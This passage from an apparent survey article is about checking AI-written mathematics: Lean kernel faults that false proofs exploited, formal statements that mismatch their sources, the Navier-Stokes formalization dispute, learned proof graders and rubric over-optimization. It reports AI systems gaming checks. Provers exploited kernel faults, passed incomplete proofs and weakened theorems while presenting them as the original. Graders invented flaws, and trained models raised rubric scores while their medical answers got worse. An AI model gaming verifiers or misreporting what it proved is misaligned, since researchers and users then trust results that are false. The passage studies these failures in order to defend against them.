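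Lean users can also check a proof with nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Nanoda inspected the parameters that the official kernel skipped, so it would have rejected a proof that exploited only the official kernel's fault. But a week-old version of nanoda had an unrelated fault. When an expression took one component out of a larger object, nanoda did not verify the name of the object's type. The false proof put an expression with the wrong type name in the parameters that the official kernel skipped. It passed both kernels because the official kernel never inspected the expression and nanoda did not detect the wrong name. Without either one of these faults, one of the kernels would have rejected the proof.

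A week before Gopinathan's report, someone had reported the nanoda fault and Bailey's project had fixed it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the earlier report. A third kernel, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it copied the official kernel's treatment of these types and had the same fault. Running several kernels gives extra protection only if they were written independently.

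Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), the notes for the repaired version, warned that the fault also worked against comparator, which was part of Lean's recommended procedure for checking suspicious proofs. This made it more serious than a fault the developers had fixed six days earlier, which did not affect comparator. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) explains that Patrick Hulin found the earlier fault with the help of the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, where cruder tricks already worked.

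People then found more faults using AI. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a system specialized in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in the kernel, all of which nanoda caught. In September, the security company Trail of Bits found the fault behind its very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem while testing an AI model on code review. That fault was in a basic function for cutting up text, not in the kernel.

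### More kernels, and one with a proof of its own

Some people suggested stopping programs from sending definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. In his view, the kernel must itself reject bad definitions, in its own process, wherever they come from.

The Lean FRO followed this principle in version 4.35.0. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command that exports a finished project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. A stricter mode also runs four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory instead of silently giving a wrong answer. If the kernels give different results for a proof, at least one of them has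 a fault. The Lean FRO (2026) had already pointed out in June that such differences expose faults that neither kernel would reveal alone.

One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a proof of its own consistency. Anthropic's Claude models wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that mathematicians can interpret all the accepted definitions and theorems as true statements about sets. The statement "false" has no such interpretation, so con-leche's method of checking cannot accept a proof of it. This excludes the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight parallel threads, with 31% fewer processor instructions than the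 official kernel.

The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The set theory in the proof is itself consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel was right to accept the consistency proof. A fault in that kernel would matter only if this particular proof happened to depend on it.
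- Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a working program and run it, do so correctly.

The last assumption is the most worrying in practice, because the agent that attacked the proved compression program had found a fault in Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. Con-ron depends on Rust's compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to share a fault with Lean's, so a proof that passes both kernels is much better protected against such faults.

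De Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to very large developments. He lists Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, another project of more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. Projects this large are also the hardest for people to inspect.

### How far to trust a checker under attack

A sceptic can argue from these cases that no checker is safe once capable systems have a reason to get past it. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes, and AI has made it easy to look for faults. A kernel fault that allows a single proof of "false" also makes every theorem provable. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura himself as saying of the Collatz case, "This is going to keep happening."

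The usual reply is that faults in checkers are public, that one repair fixes them for everyone, and that they are few, though this last claim has been harder to defend since July 2026. The Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* describes a release that repaired several kernel faults at once. Some of these could also get past comparator unless the user ran an external kernel as well. Still, searches with strong AI systems found a limited number of specific mistakes, and nanoda caught all of those that Selsam found.

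The claim that faults are public is better supported. Anyone can recheck a formal proof with a better tool, as volunteers did with hundreds of DeepSeek's proofs within days. But people need a reason to look, and a false minor theorem deep inside a project of several million lines may not attract experts the way a disproof of the Collatz conjecture does. For such projects, routine checks with independent kernels matter more than public attention.

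A repair helps only those who install it. Newer versions of Lean had already fixed the front-end fault when DeepSeek published its results, but the company was still using a version from the previous summer. Updating takes work because new versions of Lean and its library break old proofs. When one forum member moved the miniF2F proofs to a newer version, 73 of them failed, mostly because theorems had been renamed.

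Even so, these faults are easier to fix than those of a learned judge. When the model that predicted Lean's verdicts began to accept almost every invalid proof, there was no missing check to add, so its developers could only retrain it and measure again. The kernel fault had a definite location, and the kernel's developers added a test to catch it if it returned. A single version of a single checker is not enough against a system that benefits from its faults. But the cases do not show that several current, independent checkers would fail together, and the Collatz proof depended on an outdated one.

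This defence works better for accepting finished proofs than for training. People can run a repaired checker on an old proof, but repairing the checker doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. Meituan had to go back to step 80 of training. DeepSeek's small model was still writing incomplete proofs that passed a routine check when Bodla and Yang tested it in 2026, long after the forum had explained the fault.

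## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A checker without a single fault can still certify something that nobody meant to claim. Lean's kernel compares a proof with a statement written in Lean, and people have to judge whether that statement means what a mathematician had in mind. Kevin Buzzard, who compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, gives a short example on his blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

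```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false: "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is different from *c*ⁿ". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, because a false statement can be well-formed. The author had to add that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive.

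A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous than a false one, which does limited harm because nobody can prove it in a sound system. A lecture from VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, starts with the claim that every prime above 2 is odd, then gives a Lean theorem about a prime *p* that equals 4. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true, and Lean accepts a very short proof. The order-only specification for sorting was also too easy to satisfy.

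Lean's conventions for arithmetic cause subtler errors. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns values where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. For natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero gives zero, and so does the square root of a negative number. These conventions can change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook, though they don't let anyone prove a contradiction.

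For example, one textbook problem compares two sets of numbers. *M* contains all numbers of the form *a*² + 1, and *N* contains all numbers of the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive whole numbers. On paper, *N* contains everything in *M* and also the number 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so when *b* is 1, 2 or 3, Lean evaluates *b*² − 4*b* as 0 instead of a negative number, and the formula gives 5. The number 2 is then in *M* but not in *N*, so the claim that *N* contains everything in *M* is false in Lean.

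### An audit of five benchmarks

That problem comes from FormalMath, one of five standard collections of Lean problems that *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* audited. The others were miniF2F, ProofNet, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these circulate in corrected and uncorrected copies, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in all.

The researchers wrote programs that look for risky patterns in the statements. When one finds a subtraction of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the result cannot fall below zero, and it reports the subtraction only if it cannot prove this. Other programs search for values that make a statement false, as zero does in Buzzard's example, or try to show that a problem's assumptions contradict each other.

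The programs reported 4,833 findings, most of them warnings. Possible division by zero accounts for 1,518 and subtraction of natural numbers for 796. Some warnings are false alarms, because the problem rules out the bad case in a form the program does not detect. On ProverBench, a language model given the surrounding code reduced the warnings from 427 to 277 without removing any confirmed errors. The total also counts a problem once for each version that contains it, so it is not an error rate.

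For 398 of the findings, the programs produced machine-checkable evidence, such as a counterexample. Half of these findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench. If a problem file declares a claim as an axiom, a prover can cite it instead of proving it.

Programs cannot detect every difference in meaning, so the researchers also compared statements with the original problems by hand. They found faults of several types:

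| Original problem | Lean version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an inequality about triangles and determine when the two sides are equal | Left out the question about equality | Easier |
| Find the value of *f*(4, 1981) for a given function | Asked for a rule linking successive values | A different task |
| Show that 997 points have at least 1,991 different midpoints | Allowed all the points to coincide | False |
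| Prove a fact about a repeating word with a given shortest period | Counted 0 as a period, so that no word qualified | Trivial |
| Prove a formula for the solutions of an equation | Copied a source that had swapped two variables | False |

Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. The researchers corrected 20 problems with proven defects by hand. DeepSeek's small model and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, which were impossible, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Statements that are too easy raise scores. Pass rates fell when the researchers tested provers on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet from *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* by Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues. The two effects can partly cancel within one benchmark, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the statements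 are sound.

Language models can help find such faults, but in the audit they raised too many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It scored lowest on errors in the original problems and next lowest on mistranslated goals and assumptions, where the reviewer has to understand what the mathematics was meant to express. Poiroux and colleagues developed an automatic measure of faithfulness and tested such measures on 3,752 annotated examples. Their measure agrees closely with human judgement on average, but it can still be wrong about a particular statement.

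Provers sometimes expose a bad statement by accident. An AI system called Aristotle solved Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős without human help. The proof was surprisingly easy, which led people to notice that the Lean version of the problem was weaker than what Erdős had intended.

### Lean code that proves part of a paper

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports on Xena that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though many readers would take the code as a guarantee of the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code stated the main theorem in these cases. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were finished.

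One of the papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement in itself, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily mistakenly believe that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

The Lean code is still some evidence that a paper is correct. Three papers from the release have been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. Buzzard has no reason to think that closer checking would find problems in the other formalizations, but he complains that nobody has systematically compared their statements with the papers.

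### The definitions behind the finite simple groups

Comparing two statements is easy when both use familiar terms. Any mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistake in Buzzard's line about Fermat. The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check, although its Lean statement is only a few lines long. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. To understand the Lean statement, a reader has to know how the code defines each family and each exception.

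Mathlib, whose definitions human experts have reviewed, lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement therefore relies on Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, and Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter. He had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He writes that the proof by Axiom's system is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

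A proof of the classification that passes a sound checker is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of one sporadic group mistakenly described some other group, the list would be missing a group that exists, the classification would be false, and no proof of it could pass a sound checker. But a successful proof cannot rule out a definition that is too loose. If the code defined one of the infinite families so loosely that it included groups that do not belong there, the theorem would be weaker than intended and easier to prove.

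People can also test definitions without reading every line. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so proving in Lean that the group defined in the code has that many elements would catch many mistakes. Someone could also write a second definition independently and prove that the two are equivalent, much as Google DeepMind used AlphaProof to compare translations of the same problem.

### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

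A dispute in autumn 2026 concerned a proof, whereas the earlier cases concerned whether a Lean statement matched its original. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the equations can "blow up", meaning that the predicted speed becomes infinite somewhere, and published a long paper and a Lean proof. According to *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI's collection of Lean code, for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth outside force for which no well-behaved solution lasts for all time.

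Scientific American wrote that the check in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, agree that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. But they say the code gives no assurance about the argument OpenAI wrote for human readers, because the Lean proof follows a different one.

They first illustrate this with a school-level example. The claim is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof incorrectly factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the written proof was sound.

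In the Navier–Stokes paper they examine two passages. Lemma 8.6 concerns an equation with a known function *F* on one side, whose solution they write as *N*⁻¹*F*. It limits how sharply the solution can vary in terms of how sharply *F* varies:

- paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The subscript on each norm is the number of derivatives it includes, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants. The paper bounds *m* derivatives of the solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. Both proofs split *F* into waves and add up their contributions. The paper uses a sum whose terms shrink with the third power of the frequency, while the Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires an extra derivative. The Lean result is therefore weaker and does not establish the lemma as written.

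The other passage belongs to a proof that two solutions of the same problem must be identical. It limits the effect of pressure at a distance *R*. The paper's bound depends on *B*, a measure of how large the difference between the two solutions is. The Lean bound also depends on *A*, a measure of how sharply that difference changes from place to place:

- paper: (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)]
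- Lean: *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)]

The last terms agree, since dividing *R*^(−3/4) by *R* gives *R*^(−7/4). The others differ because the paper cites a known theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operator, and this introduces *A*. The two bounds are hard to compare, and either may be good enough for the purpose.

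Bastounis and colleagues state that they are not claiming OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They attribute the mismatch to how such formalizations are produced. An AI system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the written proof, so the system can repair a bad step or replace a good one. If the written proof is wrong, the system has to find another.

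How much this matters depends on what people want from the Lean code. Buzzard's test for a paper with Lean code is whether the two state the same theorem, so code that proves the theorem by a different route can still pass. The mathematician Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest packing of spheres, counts the Navier–Stokes result among the theorems that have been formalized. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says that he values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and for that purpose a different valid proof is as good as the original. OpenAI calls the code a formalization of the paper's "results", which is a narrower description than "a formalisation of the argument", the phrase used in The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

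The objection is stronger for someone who wants to learn from the written proof. Other mathematicians may reuse Lemma 8.6 with its four derivatives, a version Lean has not checked. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want such papers to go through ordinary peer review. They add that mistaken written proofs could mislead later AI systems trained on them. Axiom had a similar problem with the finite simple groups, but it reported where its Lean proof departs from the published arguments, so readers know which of those arguments the Lean proof does not verify.

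There is also a dispute about whether OpenAI proved the right theorem. OpenAI proved two of the alternatives that the rules of a million-dollar prize allow, and both include an outside force. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, writes that the proof seems eligible for the prize only through "a controversial loophole". Lean cannot settle this dispute either. Even if the Lean theorem matched the official wording perfectly, mathematicians could still disagree about whether that wording captures the question they cared about.

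### "Harder than any computational problem"

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is impossible in general, and that it is "harder than any computational problem". Their argument starts from an invented textbook whose author lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one, and calls it *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ). The author then defines *N* as the smallest natural number *n* for which *p* = 0 has no solution in natural numbers *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that obviously (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

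The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such *N*, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Lean would still accept the proof, with *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The same kind of convention makes 2 − 3 equal 0 in Lean's natural numbers.

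To decide whether *N* exists, a translator would have to search infinitely many values of *n* and, for each, rule out infinitely many possible solutions. Suppose it had a device that solved the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop, something no ordinary program can do. The device could settle each value of *n* in turn, so the translator would eventually find a suitable *n* if one existed, but would otherwise search forever. The paper proves that, once the equations have nine or more unknowns *x*, no program can decide every case even with such a device.

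The paper then complicates the definition of *N* with alternating layers of "for all" and "there exists". Each layer makes the decision harder, as measured by the number of limits a computation needs. The halting problem needs one limit, because a program can guess that another program never stops and change its answer if that program does stop. Its guesses eventually settle on the truth, although nobody can tell when they have settled. With *l* layers the decision needs *l* limits, so no fixed number of limits is enough for every *l*. "Any computational problem" in the paper's slogan means any problem that a finite number of limits can solve.

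The theorem is correct, but it covers only a translator that always answers and is always right, either with a faithful translation or with a verdict that none is possible. It does not apply to a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or to one that makes the hidden assumption explicit by writing "if such an *n* exists, then …", as a careful editor would. In real papers the author has usually proved that an object exists before using it, and the translator can translate that proof too. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a translator will fail on ordinary mathematics. Human translators have no known way to avoid the limitation either.

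ChatGPT compared each of the two Navier–Stokes passages with the Lean code in little more than three minutes. Checking by hand was slow and delicate. A model that points to likely mismatches can save experts a good deal of searching, even if nobody can trust it to find them all.

### What people still have to read

To accept a theorem based on a Lean proof, people have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof. For Fermat's Last Theorem, this means reading a line or two of arithmetic instead of 13 million lines. For the finite simple groups, it means reading about 5,600 lines of definitions out of 43.1 million lines. The saving can be smaller where Mathlib lacks the concepts. Buzzard notes on Xena that a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

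A shared library reduces this work, since one careful reading of a definition serves every later theorem that uses it. According to Hales, Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems, from over 700 contributors. But a mistake in a shared definition affects everything built on it.

It helps to settle the statement before anyone looks for a proof. Rute (2025) says Elliot Glazer would like every open problem in two public collections to be in its own file. If someone claimed a solution, anyone could paste it into Lean's online editor and see whether it compiled, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. Rute thought this would mainly help against cranks who cannot run Lean properly. Large projects need more computing power. Buzzard ran out of memory when he first tried to compile the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he would not comment on it until Anthropic had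 lent him a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Relying on AI to check whether formal statements match their sources went badly in one large trial. In spring 2026 researchers at Meta announced that they had used AI to translate much of 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 checked declarations. Hales lists the project as a milestone, but the team had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the translations themselves. In one book, the team had reported translating 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy could not find a single translation without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in algebraic geometry the system had succeeded only on material already in Mathlib.

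The amount to read will grow. Hales reports that Jared Lichtman has launched a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code and asks people to imagine the next trillion lines. If definitions made up as small a share of those trillion lines as they do in the classification of finite simple groups, people would have about 130 million lines to read, roughly 50 times the present size of Mathlib.

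## Learned graders for work no program can check

Readers can learn what a proof in ordinary prose claims without reading thousands of lines of Lean definitions. But no kernel can check such a proof, so a person or a model has to judge every step. Since 2025, language models have done much of this judging, both to train provers and to choose which of their proofs to submit.

### Gold medals for proofs in prose

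An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode of Google's model for long reasoning, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it read the official problem texts and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and had taken two to three days. Olympiad officials marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found the proofs "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow", qualities that AlphaProof's reward did not measure.

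An experimental OpenAI model got the same score without tools or internet access. Three former medallists graded its proofs, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who attributed the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing at test time rather than task-specific methods.

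Publicly available models could do nearly as well if they checked their own work. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a solution and improve it. The same model, given different instructions, then acted as verifier and listed the critical errors and gaps in the reasoning. Revision and checking continued until the solution passed five checks or the run was abandoned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. The same models had earned between 21.4% and 38.1% of the points when they picked the best of 32 attempts.

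The Olympiad is no longer near the limit of what AI can do. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to grade and to prove

In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025), DeepSeek describes in detail a method for training models on prose proofs. The method is meant to address a weakness in the usual training for mathematics, which rewards a correct final answer. Faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and many proof problems have no final answer to compare. Models trained the usual way often declared wrong proofs valid.

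The group first trained a grader. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The grader learned to read a proof without a reference solution, list its faults and predict the experts' score. Its reward was

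1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This reward let the grader earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score, even if the flaws it described did not exist. The group therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms and trained a second model to do the same, based on whether the alleged flaws existed and whether they justified the score. The group multiplied the grader's reward by this model's rating, so inventing flaws now reduced the reward. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

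The grader then supplied the reward for a prover. The prover had to write a proof and an honest assessment of it, and received

reward = 0.76 · *s* + 0.24 · (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) · *m*.

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the prover gives itself, and *m* is the rating of its self-assessment. A prover that presents a worthless proof as perfect gets 0. If it correctly explains what is wrong with the same proof, it gets 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The prover therefore scores higher by admitting a fault than by hiding it, and highest by fixing it.

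As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples to learn from. In the last two rounds of training, software labelled these examples without human help. The grader assessed each new proof many times, and the second model checked its criticisms. If enough of the harshest assessments held up, the proof received the score they gave it. If no assessment found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every assessment misses a fault, the proof can be labelled correct in the training data, so this process can't teach the grader to detect that fault.

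For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times. It revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians then marked the best proofs and judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90.

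### What a trained grader gains and gives up

A prose grader needs no autoformalization and no library of formal definitions, so it can work in any field that people can write about. DeepSeek's test set included 24 problems in geometry, where gaps in Lean's library had held AlphaProof back. The grader can also give half marks to a nearly correct proof, and the prover can use its criticisms to see what to repair.

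What it gives up is the guarantee. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, describe a system from the chip company NVIDIA that scored 30 points at the 2026 Olympiad, one more than gold required. Its training reward largely followed DeepSeek's, without the part for self-assessment. During the competition, two versions of the model assessed each proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 assessments gave it full marks. The group later tested this rule and two looser ones on 300 proofs, many of them difficult to judge:

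| Full marks required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

A jury of three other companies' models decided which proofs were correct, so even these error rates depend on learned judges. The strict rule suits a search because a good proof that it rejects can still be revised, while accepting a bad one ends the search.

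Repeated grading helps only if the graders make different mistakes. One accepted proof relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer that a counterexample refutes, yet three versions of the model each gave it full marks eight times. At the Olympiad, the system's graders estimated its score at about 32 points, and so did the outside jury when it marked the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on problems 3 and 6, where the official graders awarded one point on each. Moshkov and colleagues call this a "shared blind spot".

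Human graders don't agree perfectly either. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately put errors into solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts then marked 48 of these solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark in 58% of cases and were within a point in 85%. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the experts that well.

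It is also easier for a model to change the problem when it writes a proof in prose. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for attempting open problems, reports that models sometimes added an assumption, weakened the conclusion or proved only a special case, then presented the result as the original theorem. A grader of prose proofs has to catch such changes by reading. In Lean, a program can compare the theorem's text with the original, although LongCat-Flash-Prover showed that this is not always enough.

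### Learned judges on formal proofs

Lean proofs allow a direct test of learned judges, because Lean can say which proofs are valid. A learned judge could still be useful there if it gave credit to a proof that nearly works, which Lean's yes or no does not. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRewardBench*, built a set of 250 pairs, each with a correct proof and a broken one. They made 50 pairs in each of five ways:

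- changing one small detail of a correct proof;
- adding comments that defend a wrong step;
- writing Python code where the task requires Lean;
- making a mistake typical of AI provers;
- writing a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

In the main comparison, a judge got credit for a pair only if it chose the correct proof in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%. The best specialized theorem prover scored 24.4%, and DeepSeek's small prover scored 9.4%. The small prover chose the correct proof 94.9% of the time when it came first and 9.8% when it came second, so it nearly always picked the proof it saw first. Five models trained as judges recognized the Python code in 80% to 100% of pairs but got at most 22% of the long, failing proofs right.

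The main finding is that skill at writing proofs does not carry over to judging them. Ulusan and colleagues suggest this is partly because provers train on correct proofs and may never learn to identify errors. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoided this problem by training one model on both tasks.

The ranking is less certain because Claude Opus 4.5 also produced the broken proofs, and stronger models have since appeared. The benchmark also tests only whether a judge can recognize a correct proof, which Lean already does better. A prover stuck on a hard problem would need a judge that can tell which of two failed proofs is closer to success, and the benchmark does not test this.

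### Rubrics for medical advice and writing

No proof assistant can check a reply to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever". Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a language model decide which criteria the answer meets. The usual reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) weighted essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7, optional ones at 0.3, and avoiding a serious mistake at 0.9. They point out that an exact check is a special case of this weighted scoring, with a single criterion that is verified by a program.

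In one of their experiments, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others. The questions came from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards, and the group varied what it had to go on:

| What the judge used | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
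| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In the three rubric versions, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score instead of adding up weights. A rubric raised the result by up to 12 percentage points over judging without one. A model with a good reference answer could write a rubric about as useful as a person's.

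Rubrics can also work well for writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a writing benchmark rose from 49.2 to 64.6 after training on rubrics. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The same method had a very different result in medicine.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

At first, training a system against a learned judge tends to raise both the judge's scores and the true quality of the system's work. If training continues, the scores can keep rising while quality falls, which is called over-optimization. This is a form of reward hacking, and it can happen gradually, without a single obvious trick.

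In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested what happens when a language model is optimized against a learned grader. They used one large reward model in place of human judgement, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimized a language model against the imitations. The scores given by the imitations kept rising, but the scores given by the original rose, levelled off and eventually fell. The problem was less severe when the imitations were larger and trained on more data.

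*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a medical experiment in which the model's score on rubrics like those in its training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' separate criteria for appropriate answers fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. The reply about the feverish baby ran to 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. Two judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%.

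The researchers traced much of the damage to the adding up of weights. Suppose a rubric for the fever question has four criteria: say when to seek urgent care (1.0), ask the baby's age (0.7), mention fluids (0.3) and avoid dangerous medicines (0.9). An answer that omits urgent care but meets the rest still earns 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. To see whether real rubrics had this weakness, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed:

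| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning shifted the reward by about one point. Under the weighted sum, leaving out the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than this noise.

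The second reward puts related criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a clause that cancels its credit for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. If urgent care and the baby's age formed one group in the fever example, the incomplete answer would earn at most 1.2 / 2.9, or 0.41. Training with grouped criteria produced a rubric score of 35.0 and an appropriateness score of 36.8. Both scores are higher than with the weighted sum, but appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

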